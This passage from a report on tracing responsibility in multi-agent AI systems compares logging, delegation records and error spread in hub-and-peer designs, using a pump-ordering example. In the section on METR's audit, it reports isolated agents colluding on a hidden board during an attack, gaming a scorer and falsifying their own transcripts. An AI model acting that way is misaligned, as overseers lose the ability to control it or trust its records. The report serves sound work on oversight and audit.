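Now suppose the firm builds a coordinator that hands research, comparison and ordering to three sub-agents of its own. The system is a star only if the sub-agents report to the coordinator and don't pass work among themselves. In either arrangement, the coordinator may miss much of their reasoning. This matters less for accountability than it seems to, because there is one operator. The finance director can demand every log from the same department, and that department cannot blame an outside company for what its sub-agents did. If nobody kept the logs, the firm could still be unable to find the cause of a problem, but its own management would be at fault.

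Some systems that use A2A still have a star shape. Salesforce's *Agent2Agent protocol* describes a client agent that acts as an orchestrator and assigns work to several agents below it. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* gives an example in which an orchestrator delegates to a specialist written in another programming language. In *A2A as tool*, a tutorial in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the developer offers helper agents over A2A and runs all the agents in a single process. This set-up has one operator and is closer to version A than to version B, although it uses A2A.

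The Salesforce arrangement is harder to classify, because the agents below the orchestrator may belong to different companies. Here, the central structure can help the firm catch mistakes. An orchestrator at the firm could ask the sourcing agent only for an offer, give the offer and the manager's instruction to a second agent for comparison, and place the order itself. It could then notice that the pump's inlet was 10 millimetres too wide without knowing how the sourcing agent found the pump. The firm would lose that protection if it let the sourcing agent order directly, even though a diagram would still show the orchestrator at the centre.

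Agents may also form connections that no designer intended. Suppose the firm runs two purchasing agents for different factories and means to keep them apart, but both can write to a shared folder. If one leaves a note there recommending a seller and the other acts on it, the firm has a peer-to-peer link that appears on no diagram. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during the July attack on the company Hugging Face. Such links can form even when one operator runs all the agents and planned no connections between them. The timing matters because the link forms while the agents are running, and the operator has no reason to monitor a channel it does not know about.

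Real systems will probably combine several of these arrangements. In Jones and Blount's example, a restaurant's manager agent reads the stock records through MCP and uses A2A to order ingredients from supplier agents, which may suggest a substitute when something has run out. If the kitchen runs short because the manager agent misread the stock, the restaurant can find the mistake in its own host's log, since that part of the system is a star. If an unsuitable substitute arrives, part of the explanation lies with the supplier, and having several operators makes it harder to find. If the agent chose a supplier new to the restaurant, the owner may find that nobody agreed in advance who would bear the cost of a bad delivery. Classifying the whole system as "centralised" or "peer-to-peer" would not help her work out which of these problems she had.

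## Reconstructing what happened from the records

To explain why a 50-millimetre pump arrived instead of a 40-millimetre one, an auditor needs to know what each agent did and in what order, what information it had, whose authority it acted on, and where it handed work to another agent. Even a log with thousands of entries can omit one of these details.

### Five requirements for a record

Nian and colleagues turn this need into five requirements. Action recoverability means the record contains every action a policy covers, in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing that the host called the payment server is of little use without the part number. Lifecycle coverage means the record also contains the retries, refusals, approvals and handovers around an action. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version.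 If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

Policy checkability means that an auditor can decide mechanically, from the record alone, whether the system kept a given rule. The answer may be yes, no or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable whenever it depends on a field that all the relevant entries lack, however many entries there are. For example, if the firm's log has no field for the terms of sale, the firm could store every call its agents make for ten years and still not know how many orders broke a rule against non-refundable purchases.

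Responsibility attribution means the record links an action back through each agent to the person who set the task. Evidence integrity means someone can detect changes to the record. Nian and colleagues grade it on a scale. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

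Some of these requirements can be met with little delay when an agent calls a tool. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts each call, checks it against the operator's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis recorded the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of agents behind it, which the firm would most need in version B. The team was testing its own tool, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system against all five requirements.

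### Two logs of one purchase

In version A, the host's log of the purchase might look like this.

```
HOST'S LOG (the firm)
09:00  instruction  replace pump, 40 mm inlet, under 5,000 euros
09:01  call 39      search: pump sellers              -> 6 sellers
09:02  call 40      catalogue: model, 40 mm inlet     -> part P-50
09:03  approval     manager shown P-50, 4,650 euros   -> approved
09:03  call 41      place_order: P-50, 4,650 euros    -> input_required
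09:04  approval     manager shown "no returns"        -> accepted
09:04  call 42      place_order, with her answer      -> web address
09:07  call 43      place_order, repeated             -> complete, order 7731
```

The wrong part enters at call 40, so the auditor knows to ask for the catalogue operator's records next.

In version B, suppose that the auditor has the firm's log and has somehow also obtained the third company's.

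```
FIRM'S LOG
09:00  instruction  replace pump, 40 mm inlet, under 5,000 euros
09:01  task F-1     sent to sourcing agent with all three details
09:26  task F-1     completed: order 7731, 4,650 euros, Friday

  >>> MISSING LINK: no entry connects task F-1 with task S-7 <<<

THIRD COMPANY'S LOG
09:10  task S-7     received: "this model or an equivalent", under 5,000 euros
09:21  order 7731   placed with seller: 50 mm inlet, no returns
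09:22  task S-7     completed: order 7731, 4,650 euros, Friday
```

Together, these two logs cover every exchange in the chain, but they don't show how the exchanges are connected. Only the second company's log would show that its agent opened task S-7 to carry out task F-1. The auditor can still link the two logs because the order number appears in both, and can then infer that the inlet size was lost between 09:01 and 09:10. The firm could also have found the third company without the second's help, by asking the seller who placed order 7731. Having the order number was partly luck. If the sourcing agent had reported its own reference number instead, the firm would have had to work back from the delivery label. Even with a matching order number, the auditor can't rule out a fourth company between the second and the third.

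### Which request an action belongs to

Even a complete log from a single firm may not show which request led to which action. Suppose two managers use the purchasing agent on the same morning, one for a pump and the other for a filter. The agent searches for both, reads the same catalogue for both and retries some calls. The log shows that the agent looked up a 50-millimetre inlet at 09:02, but the lookup could have been for either item.

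*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can't establish which delegation an event was carried out under. The paper defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. An ordinary log records each event's time, agent, action and result, and perhaps which event caused which, but it does not record the delegation. In the paper's example, six events in two traces involve reading and posting in several office tools. An auditor could assign the events to two delegations by trace or by tool, and both assignments fit the log exactly. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations so that each has at least one, and the log is consistent with all of them.

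The proof adds little to its premise, since a fact omitted from a log can't be recovered unless something else reveals it. It is still useful because investigators often treat trace identifiers or closeness in time as conclusive. Identifiers such as MCP's trace fields link a call to the further calls it sets off, but these links may not match the lines of authority. A retry an hour later may belong to the same delegation as the first attempt without any recorded causal link between them, and one connected series of calls may serve two people's requests.

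Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if an auditor can recover from its records every event carried out under each delegation, including events under any further delegations that descend from it, without guessing from timing. This must be possible even when tasks overlap and agents retry or start other agents. It requires a lasting delegation identifier on every event, a record of authority separate from the record of causes, a link from each new delegation to its parent, and a common vocabulary so that an auditor can compare actions in different tools.

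They propose to collect this information at a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway issues each delegation identifier and ties it to a person or service whose identity it has checked. It attaches the identifier to every call, adds the parent delegation if there is one, and translates the tool's own operation into a basic verb such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke". If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records that fact explicitly, so that an auditor doesn't mistake missing data for an action that nobody delegated. The gateway does not need to read prompts or documents. Since it issues the identifiers, an agent can't shift the blame for its call by attaching someone else's identifier.

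Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how poorly other methods perform. One workflow had an agent read from several tools in parallel, another had agents start other agents, and a third had many failures and retries. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events in the parallel workflow, where a typical delegation was split into 35 causally separate pieces, and 4% in the retry workflow, where it was split into 55. The same method recovered a median of 100% in the workflow where agents started other agents, but only because the simulation happened to give each delegation a single connected trace.

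In every workflow, a method that combined traces, sessions and time windows recovered a median of 100% of a delegation's events. Including other people's events does not lower this score, so treating the whole log as one group would also score 100%. By the paper's other measure, the combined method left between 1,107 and 107,718 possible groupings, depending on the workflow. The paper's text and results table differ on which methods produced two of the other figures, so the exact ranking of the alternatives is uncertain.

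The gateway scored perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulation's correct answers came from the gateway's own records. The score also applies only to events that passed through the gateway, and coverage was set at 80%. In a small working deployment with about 70,000 events, the extra fields took up 247 bytes per event and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a company that sells log analysis software, expect this overhead to rise at production scale.

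Their design does not depend on a central host, so each company in version B could run its own gateway. The second company's gateway could record the firm's delegation as the parent of the company's own request to the broker. An auditor with the logs would then find the firm's identifier next to task S-7 and would not need the lucky order number. But the three companies would have to agree to accept and pass on one another's identifiers, and the firm would have to trust each company's gateway to link them correctly.

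### The attribution gap

The seller in version B has no reason to be suspicious, because the order comes from a customer with a valid account and a working payment method. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for cases like this, in which a call passes every identity check but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. The paper describes such a call as more dangerous than one with no valid identity, because it looks legitimate and nobody has a reason to stop it.

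Their review of 89 sources attributes the gap to three problems. An investigator has to match events from agents that run at the same time and log in different formats. Each agent has to pass on the task and its limits, but an agent in the middle may summarise or drop them, as the sourcing agent drops the inlet size. And all the logs have to still exist when the investigator needs them. If the broker deletes its logs after 30 days and the firm installs the pump on day 40, the broker's logs of the purchase are already gone, and good records at the other two companies can't replace them.

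Surapani and colleagues want logs to include the person's instruction, the authority in force, the inputs and outputs, the state of the delegation chain, the result of each policy check, and links from each action to what caused it. Even then, a record may prove less than it appears to. The manager's digital signature on the instruction would show that someone with her key approved "replace the pump", but not that she wanted this pump. Stronger cryptography can't prove that either, because a model chose the pump by interpreting her words.

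They compare existing techniques and find that those for attribution and tamper-resistant audit work well inside one organisation but fail at its boundary, because they assume a single custodian of the records. A firm that ran all three agents in version B could be that custodian, even though its agents delegated to one another directly. Version A has the same problem at the catalogue server if another company runs it. On this evidence, divided ownership explains more of the gap than peer delegation does, although the researchers' ratings of the techniques are judgements about published work, not measurements of systems in use.

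To show how common the gap is, Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The survey comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, which announced that 28% can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The phrase "human sponsor" appears on the website of Strata Identity (2026), which sponsored the survey, while the news report *Survey surfaces raft of AI agent identity management challenges* uses "an initiating system or human". A trail that ends at a server account may not lead to anyone who can answer for the action, so the share of organisations that can always trace actions to a person may be below 28%.

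Even if the figure is representative, it doesn't follow that accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments, as Surapani and colleagues suggest. An organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would fall outside the 28%, as would one that can usually trace them but not reliably. The survey drew 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The figure supports the conclusion that many organisations had poor records of their own agents a year ago. It can't show whether central hosts leave better records than peers, because it doesn't separate the two.

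### The odds of a complete chain

When several operators hold the logs, investigators are less likely to get a complete record. As a simplified example, suppose a task passes through five operators in sequence, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of keeping and disclosing its log. The chance that all five logs are available is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about four in ten investigations would lack at least one log.

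The messages between operators are much more likely to survive, provided both sides store them in full. A handover is then lost only if two neighbouring operators both fail to produce their logs. The chance of recovering all four handovers is 96.3%, which is the sum of the chances that no log is missing (59.0%), that one is missing (32.8%), that two non-neighbouring logs are missing (4.4%), and that the first, third and fifth are missing (0.1%).

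The same five operators could instead form a star, with the firm's host at the centre and four tool servers run by other companies. The host's log covers all four exchanges and is available 90% of the time. When it is missing, the four tool operators' logs can replace it if all of them are available, which raises the chance of having a complete record to 96.6%.

| | Line of five operators | Host and four tool operators |
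|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in the firm's own log | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Chance that all four exchanges are recoverable | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Chance that all five logs are available | 59.0% | 59.0% |

On these assumptions, the shape of the network makes almost no difference to an auditor who can demand everyone's logs, but a large difference to a firm that has only its own. The line also has a weakness that these percentages don't reflect. If a middle operator's log is missing, the auditor has the messages on either side of the gap but no entry connecting them, as with tasks F-1 and S-7. A shared delegation identifier in both messages would connect them.

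Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Five companies that use the same log-storage service might lose everything on the same day, and a company whose neighbour refuses to cooperate may refuse as well. If each log is still available 90% of the time, the chance of having all five can range from 50%, when no two logs are ever missing together, to 90%, when they are always missing together.

An auditor can sometimes recover part of what happened without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text as it is written, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly, but it did far worse in a test that stripped out every agent's identifier. The method would be little help to the firm, because the confirmation contains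 only three copied facts and the mistake lies in what the agents left out.

### Keeping a check on the record-keeper

A log also has to be accurate, and a false one is easier to challenge when one company delegates to another, because each has its own copy of the request and neither controls both. If the second company claims that the firm never mentioned the inlet size, the firm can produce its copy and demand the second company's. In version A, the outside tool operators have their own copies of the calls, but only the host has a record of what it showed the manager and what she clicked. If she denies having seen the warning about returns, the evidence against her is a log kept by the IT department, which chose the agent and may want to shift the blame to her.

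When two copies of a log disagree, an outsider trying to tell which is wrong needs something that fixed the log's contents before the dispute began. Hash-chaining alone is not enough, because a company that controls its whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. A signature is not enough either, because the company can sign the new version.

*PeerReview* (Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel, 2007) describes such a mechanism for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer records every message it sends or receives in a hash-chained log. It sends a signed copy of its latest hash with each message, and the recipient returns its own signed hash in the acknowledgement. The signed hash commits the sender to everything in its log up to that point. If the sender later produces a log that doesn't lead to that hash, the mismatch proves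 that it altered the log. If it shows different logs to different people, two of its signed hashes won't fit into a single chain, and anyone who holds both can prove the inconsistency.

PeerReview also assigns each computer a group of others as witnesses. The witnesses collect its signed hashes from the computers it has dealt with, then request its log and replay it. To do this, they run a reference copy of its software on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. A difference is evidence of a fault, which any third party can check by repeating the replay. A computer that won't hand over its log remains under suspicion until it does. If every computer has at least one honest witness, the witnesses eventually detect any fault that affects an honest computer, and an honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. None of this requires a central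 party that sees every message.

Exchanging signed hashes would suit version B well. The second company could not alter its copy of the firm's request unnoticed, and the firm could not invent an inlet size afterwards. Neither company would have to reveal how its agents work.

Replay is much harder with language models, because PeerReview requires software that always produces the same output from the same inputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Mishra and Sharad note that an agent may follow a different sequence of tool calls each time it receives the same request. A replay could therefore differ from the log even if the agent had done nothing wrong. A witness could try to reproduce the random choices, but would also need the exact version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn, and probably similar hardware, since small rounding differences can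 change a word and everything after it. The witness would also need the agent's instructions and tools, which an operator of an opaque agent wants to keep secret.

A partial replay is more practical. The witness accepts the model's logged outputs as given and reruns only the ordinary software around the model. This can show whether the sourcing agent's software enforced the 5,000-euro limit or asked for an approval its rules required, but not whether the logged outputs came from the model.

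Even a perfect replay would not detect the mistake with the pump. PeerReview counts a computer as faulty only when it departs from its reference software. The broker agent received a request for "this model or an equivalent" and may have done what its model and instructions would always lead it to do. If so, replay would find no fault, even though the choice was poor. But the signed messages would show that the inlet size was already missing from the request when it reached the broker.

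### An audit of 1,200 agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these ideas on a far larger scale. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their shared message board. The investigators had a copy of those posts, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

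From these records, the investigators dated the first message on the main board to the evening of 8 July, found that over 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They could also trace delegation between agents. One agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents often passed its assignments on. Of 30 agents whose records the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with that one agent.

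Although nobody had planned this peer-to-peer delegation, it left an unusually good record. The agents had no host, but most of their messages passed through one board, and a single company held the board's contents and the transcripts. Investigators of a similar episode spread over 50 companies would have had to request records from each one.

Other parts of the story remained uncertain. The data lacked a small share of the agents' communication and activity, some of which took place on other boards. The investigators had to reconstruct timestamps, which may contain small errors, and they could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The software that sorted messages by topic was especially poor at telling attempts to trick the test's automatic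 scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small. Signing and hash-chaining would not have helped if the entry was already false when the system signed it. The defence is to have a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway, write the log. Surapani and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

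In Bovens's terms, the actor, OpenAI, largely decided what the forum could examine. OpenAI held the evidence about its own conduct, set the period under investigation, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. It cooperated when the investigators pointed out gaps in the first sets of transcripts, inviting them back and providing a fuller set. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

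That limited the questions the investigation could answer. It did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants future investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months and would need records of how the developer trained the model as well as records of what the agents did.

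## How errors spread and how well they can be traced

In version B, the sourcing agent left the inlet size out of its request and no later agent noticed. Supporters of central hosts would expect a coordinator to catch more mistakes of this kind. Two sets of experiments on this question seem at first to disagree. Other researchers have found that it is hard to work out which agent caused a failure, even with complete records.

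### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five arrangements of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). In the first, a single agent worked alone. In the second, independent agents worked on the same task without communicating, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave work to three agents and checked their results for up to five rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debated directly for three rounds and settled on an answer. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also allowed some messages between peers.

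The revised version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of an arrangement, a model and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and total budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so that differences in the results would come from the arrangement.

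In this study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The agents in decentralised teams communicate as peers, so by this measure peers do about 1.8 times as badly as a centralised team. People often quote only the figures for independent agents and centralised teams, which differ by a factor of nearly four. That can be mistaken for a comparison between peers and a central host, but the independent agents never exchange messages.

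These figures measure trace-level error amplification, which is the extra computing work caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in the record of each run. They don't count wrong answers, so a team that wastes effort on a misunderstanding and then gives the right answer still scores badly. Task-level error amplification is closer to what the firm with the broken pump cares about. It is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. If a single agent fails 50 tasks in 100 and a team fails 55, the team's task-level amplification is 1.1.

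| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the completion rates by division. Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for task-level amplification, but only the independent agents reach that range here. The completion rates are also slightly uncertain, because the paper presents them as covering all six benchmarks, while the averages for single agents and centralised teams match the means of only four, without software repair and command-line work. Allowing for that uncertainty, the decentralised and centralised teams failed about equally often, and neither did much better or worse than a single agent.

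Results varied widely between tasks, so a firm choosing between the two designs would learn more from looking at its task than from the averages. In financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news separately, a single agent completed 34.9% of the tasks, a decentralised team 60.9% and a centralised team 63.1%. In the planning game, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent completed 56.8%, the decentralised team 33.2% and the centralised team 28.2%. The orchestrator in the game tended to split a job of a few steps among agents that had nothing useful to add. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web research and office tasks, and slightly worse on software repair.

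### What a second agent catches

Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The pump case most resembles context omission, in which an agent fails to use a fact established earlier.

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
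| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Coordination failure | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from agents checking one another's work, with or without an orchestrator. An orchestrator adds a smaller improvement on omissions and contradictions, but none on numerical drift (errors that build up through rounding or conversion). Hybrid teams, which have both an orchestrator and messages between peers, had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%.

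However, the agents in this experiment's decentralised teams all started from the same task description, so any of them could notice that another had forgotten part of it. In version B, the broker agent never received the manager's instruction, so it could not have pointed out that the inlet size was missing from the request, although it could have asked whether there was one. The study did not test a chain of separate companies, but the 11.2% probably understates how often such a chain would lose a detail.

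The statistical evidence that error amplification affects results is weak too. Kim and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a configuration's performance from the ability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Trace-level amplification has no detectable effect once the model controls for other features of coordination (p = 0.658). The full model explains about 37% of the variation in configurations held back from the fitting (cross-validated R squared = 0.373), and a simpler version that uses only ability, tools and the number of agents explains 36% (0.360).

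The design made such an effect hard to find. The researchers measured one amplification figure for each arrangement and used it for every benchmark, so the statistical model had only five values to work with and could not easily separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the arrangements. The result leaves open whether amplification does harm. The model was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it correctly identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested it on three newer AI models doing web research, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, when in fact a centralised or decentralised team did.

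### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about hubs in *From Spark to Fire*. They treat an error as something like an infection and follow a single false claim through a network of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or relies on it. The probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t* is *s*ᵢ(*t*), which changes as follows.

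*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here *β* is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim persuades an agent that reads it, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round, for example after checking it. The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first part of the formula covers agents that keep an earlier mistake, and the second covers agents that are newly persuaded. An agent is more likely to adopt the claim if it reads it from several colleagues. If *β* is 0.4, an agent that reads two colleagues who have both adopted the claim has a 1 − 0.6², or 64%, chance of adopting it too.

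While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if *βρ* > *δ*. Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network, the largest eigenvalue (in absolute size) of the matrix that records which agents read which. It is roughly the number of agents that each affected agent reaches per round once the claim is circulating. In a mesh of five agents, where all read one another, *ρ* is 4. In a star of five, the hub reaches four workers but each worker reaches only the hub, so *ρ* is the square root of 4 × 1, which is 2. If agents drop a claim 10% of the time (*δ* = 0.1), it spreads in the star when *β* exceeds 0.05 and in the mesh when *β* exceeds 0.025, so by this condition alone the mesh is more vulnerable.

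The condition fails for a chain in which messages travel only one way. The spectral radius of such a chain is zero, so the condition predicts no growth at any value of *β*, yet in the experiment a five-agent chain ended with 92% of its agents affected. The condition describes self-reinforcing growth, which requires messages to circulate. In a one-way chain, an error can reach the last agent without such growth, by passing from each agent to the next. The request for a pump in version B travelled along a chain, so the firm could not rely on a calculation that put the chain below the threshold.

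To fit the model, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each network. They used a random codeword as the "error" and counted the agents whose output contained it.

| Network | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
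| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Each link in the mesh passed on the codeword less reliably than a link in the star, but the mesh has more links, and almost every agent in both networks ended up with it. The codeword has no meaning, so no agent had a reason to reject it. The near-zero values of *δ* may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents would correct a real mistake.

In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues used something closer to a real error, an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the first agent in teams built with six popular software frameworks, two each for chain, star and mesh networks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, a chain, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. The notice again reached agents quickly in both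 the star and the mesh.

### Where the error begins

Knowing where the error started makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Xie and colleagues repeated their test on two star-shaped teams, planting the notice with either the hub or one of the workers.

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at the hub | Infection rate, error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

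An orchestrator that accepts a false claim passes it to every agent, while a worker's false claim reaches the others only if the orchestrator repeats it. Kim and colleagues studied mistakes the teams made on their own rather than planting errors. Many of those mistakes would have begun with the agents doing the detailed work, where an orchestrator could catch them. That would explain how an orchestrator can stop errors from spreading in one study and spread them in the other.

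This explanation has some gaps. Kim and colleagues do not report where their teams' errors began, and their trace-level measure counts wasted work, whereas Xie and colleagues count the agents that adopt a claim. The low rates for workers may also overstate how well the hub stops errors. One worker makes up a quarter of a four-agent team, so if the infection rate is the average share of agents affected, a rate of 9.7% means that in most runs even the worker with the false notice never used it. The supervisor in LangGraph decides which worker acts next, and it may not have called on that worker, in which case the error never started and the supervisor had nothing to detect.

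The quality of the hub may also matter less than the star-shaped tests suggest. Kim and colleagues built centralised teams for web research that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did slightly better than the reverse in all three families of models, for example 42% against 37% with Anthropic's. If the orchestrator's mistakes were the main danger, a weak orchestrator should have done more harm than weak workers. The differences are only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance.

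In version A of the pump example, these results favour the host when the catalogue tool returns a 50-millimetre part. The host has the manager's instruction and can compare the two sizes, provided someone has built that check. The results count against the host if it misreads the instruction and writes "50 mm" in its first request, because every tool then receives the wrong size and none has the instruction to compare it with. In version B, a misreading by the sourcing agent would spread down the chain in a similar way, since the broker receives only what the sourcing agent writes.

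Containing errors may not require a coordinating agent. Xie and colleagues built software that intercepts each message between agents, splits it into individual claims and checks each one against those already confirmed. It sends false claims back to the agent that made them. In tests with planted falsehoods, the strictest setting kept them out of the final result in 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The software worked in both mesh and star networks, but used about four and a half times as many tokens per usable result as self-review. When it could detect false claims but not block them, it protected only 3% of runs, about the same as having no protection.

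The software keeps one record of confirmed claims for the whole team and has access to every message. A single operator could install it however its agents are connected. The three companies in version B would have to agree on who runs it, and the broker would have to let that party read its messages. Even then, the software might miss the problem with the pump. The request for "this model or an equivalent" leaves out a claim but contains no false ones, so the software would have to compare the request with the manager's instruction and treat the omission as an error.

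### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying, from the record of a failed run, which agent caused the failure and at which step. A person or a program can do this, but companies want to automate it because the records are long and a team that fixes the wrong agent will see the same failure again.

The first benchmark for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and step, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs labelled by experts. Its records included each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Language models identified the right agent in a little over half the cases and the right step in about 13%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that the incomplete records partly explain these results. They judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases even a developer could not reliably find the cause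 from outputs alone.

Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full traces. Each trace includes the inputs and outputs of every step, and metadata such as the task, agent configuration and system design. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The team then asked language models to do the same. The main results use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best method that worked from the trace alone let the model look up individual steps as needed.

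| What the model could examine | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without either | 54% | 17% |

Better records help, especially in finding the step. Even so, the model tracing the failures picked the wrong agent about one time in three and the wrong step more than two times in three. Its accuracy on steps is far better than chance, since one of the systems called its language model 29 times in an average run. But the tracing model had also been given the correct answer to the task, or the results of software tests, to compare with the agents' output. Without that help, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. A newer model might do better, and in the paper's comparison of six models, the larger ones generally did.

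Chen and colleagues also tried replaying runs. Their method picks up to three suspect steps, reruns the system with a corrected input at each one, and checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised accuracy only slightly, to 66.7% for identifying the agent and 33.3% for identifying the step. In version B, even that gain would require all three companies to agree to rerun their agents for an investigator.

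Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, and most of its decisive mistakes came early. The model found the right step in 8% of cases when the mistake came in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may do no visible harm until much later, whereas a failed web search shows up immediately. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of failures across the benchmark, so an investigator still has to consider the coordinator as a possible source of the error.

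### Many agents, or many companies?

One of the three systems in TraceElephant, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software. It offers a useful comparison for judging whether these scores show that failures become hard to trace when agents pass work among themselves. Chen and colleagues treated SWE-Agent's planning, orchestration and tool-use parts as the possible sources of a failure.

| System | Failed runs | Correct agent or part | Correct step |
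|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (assembles a team for each task) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (fixed team with an orchestrator) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

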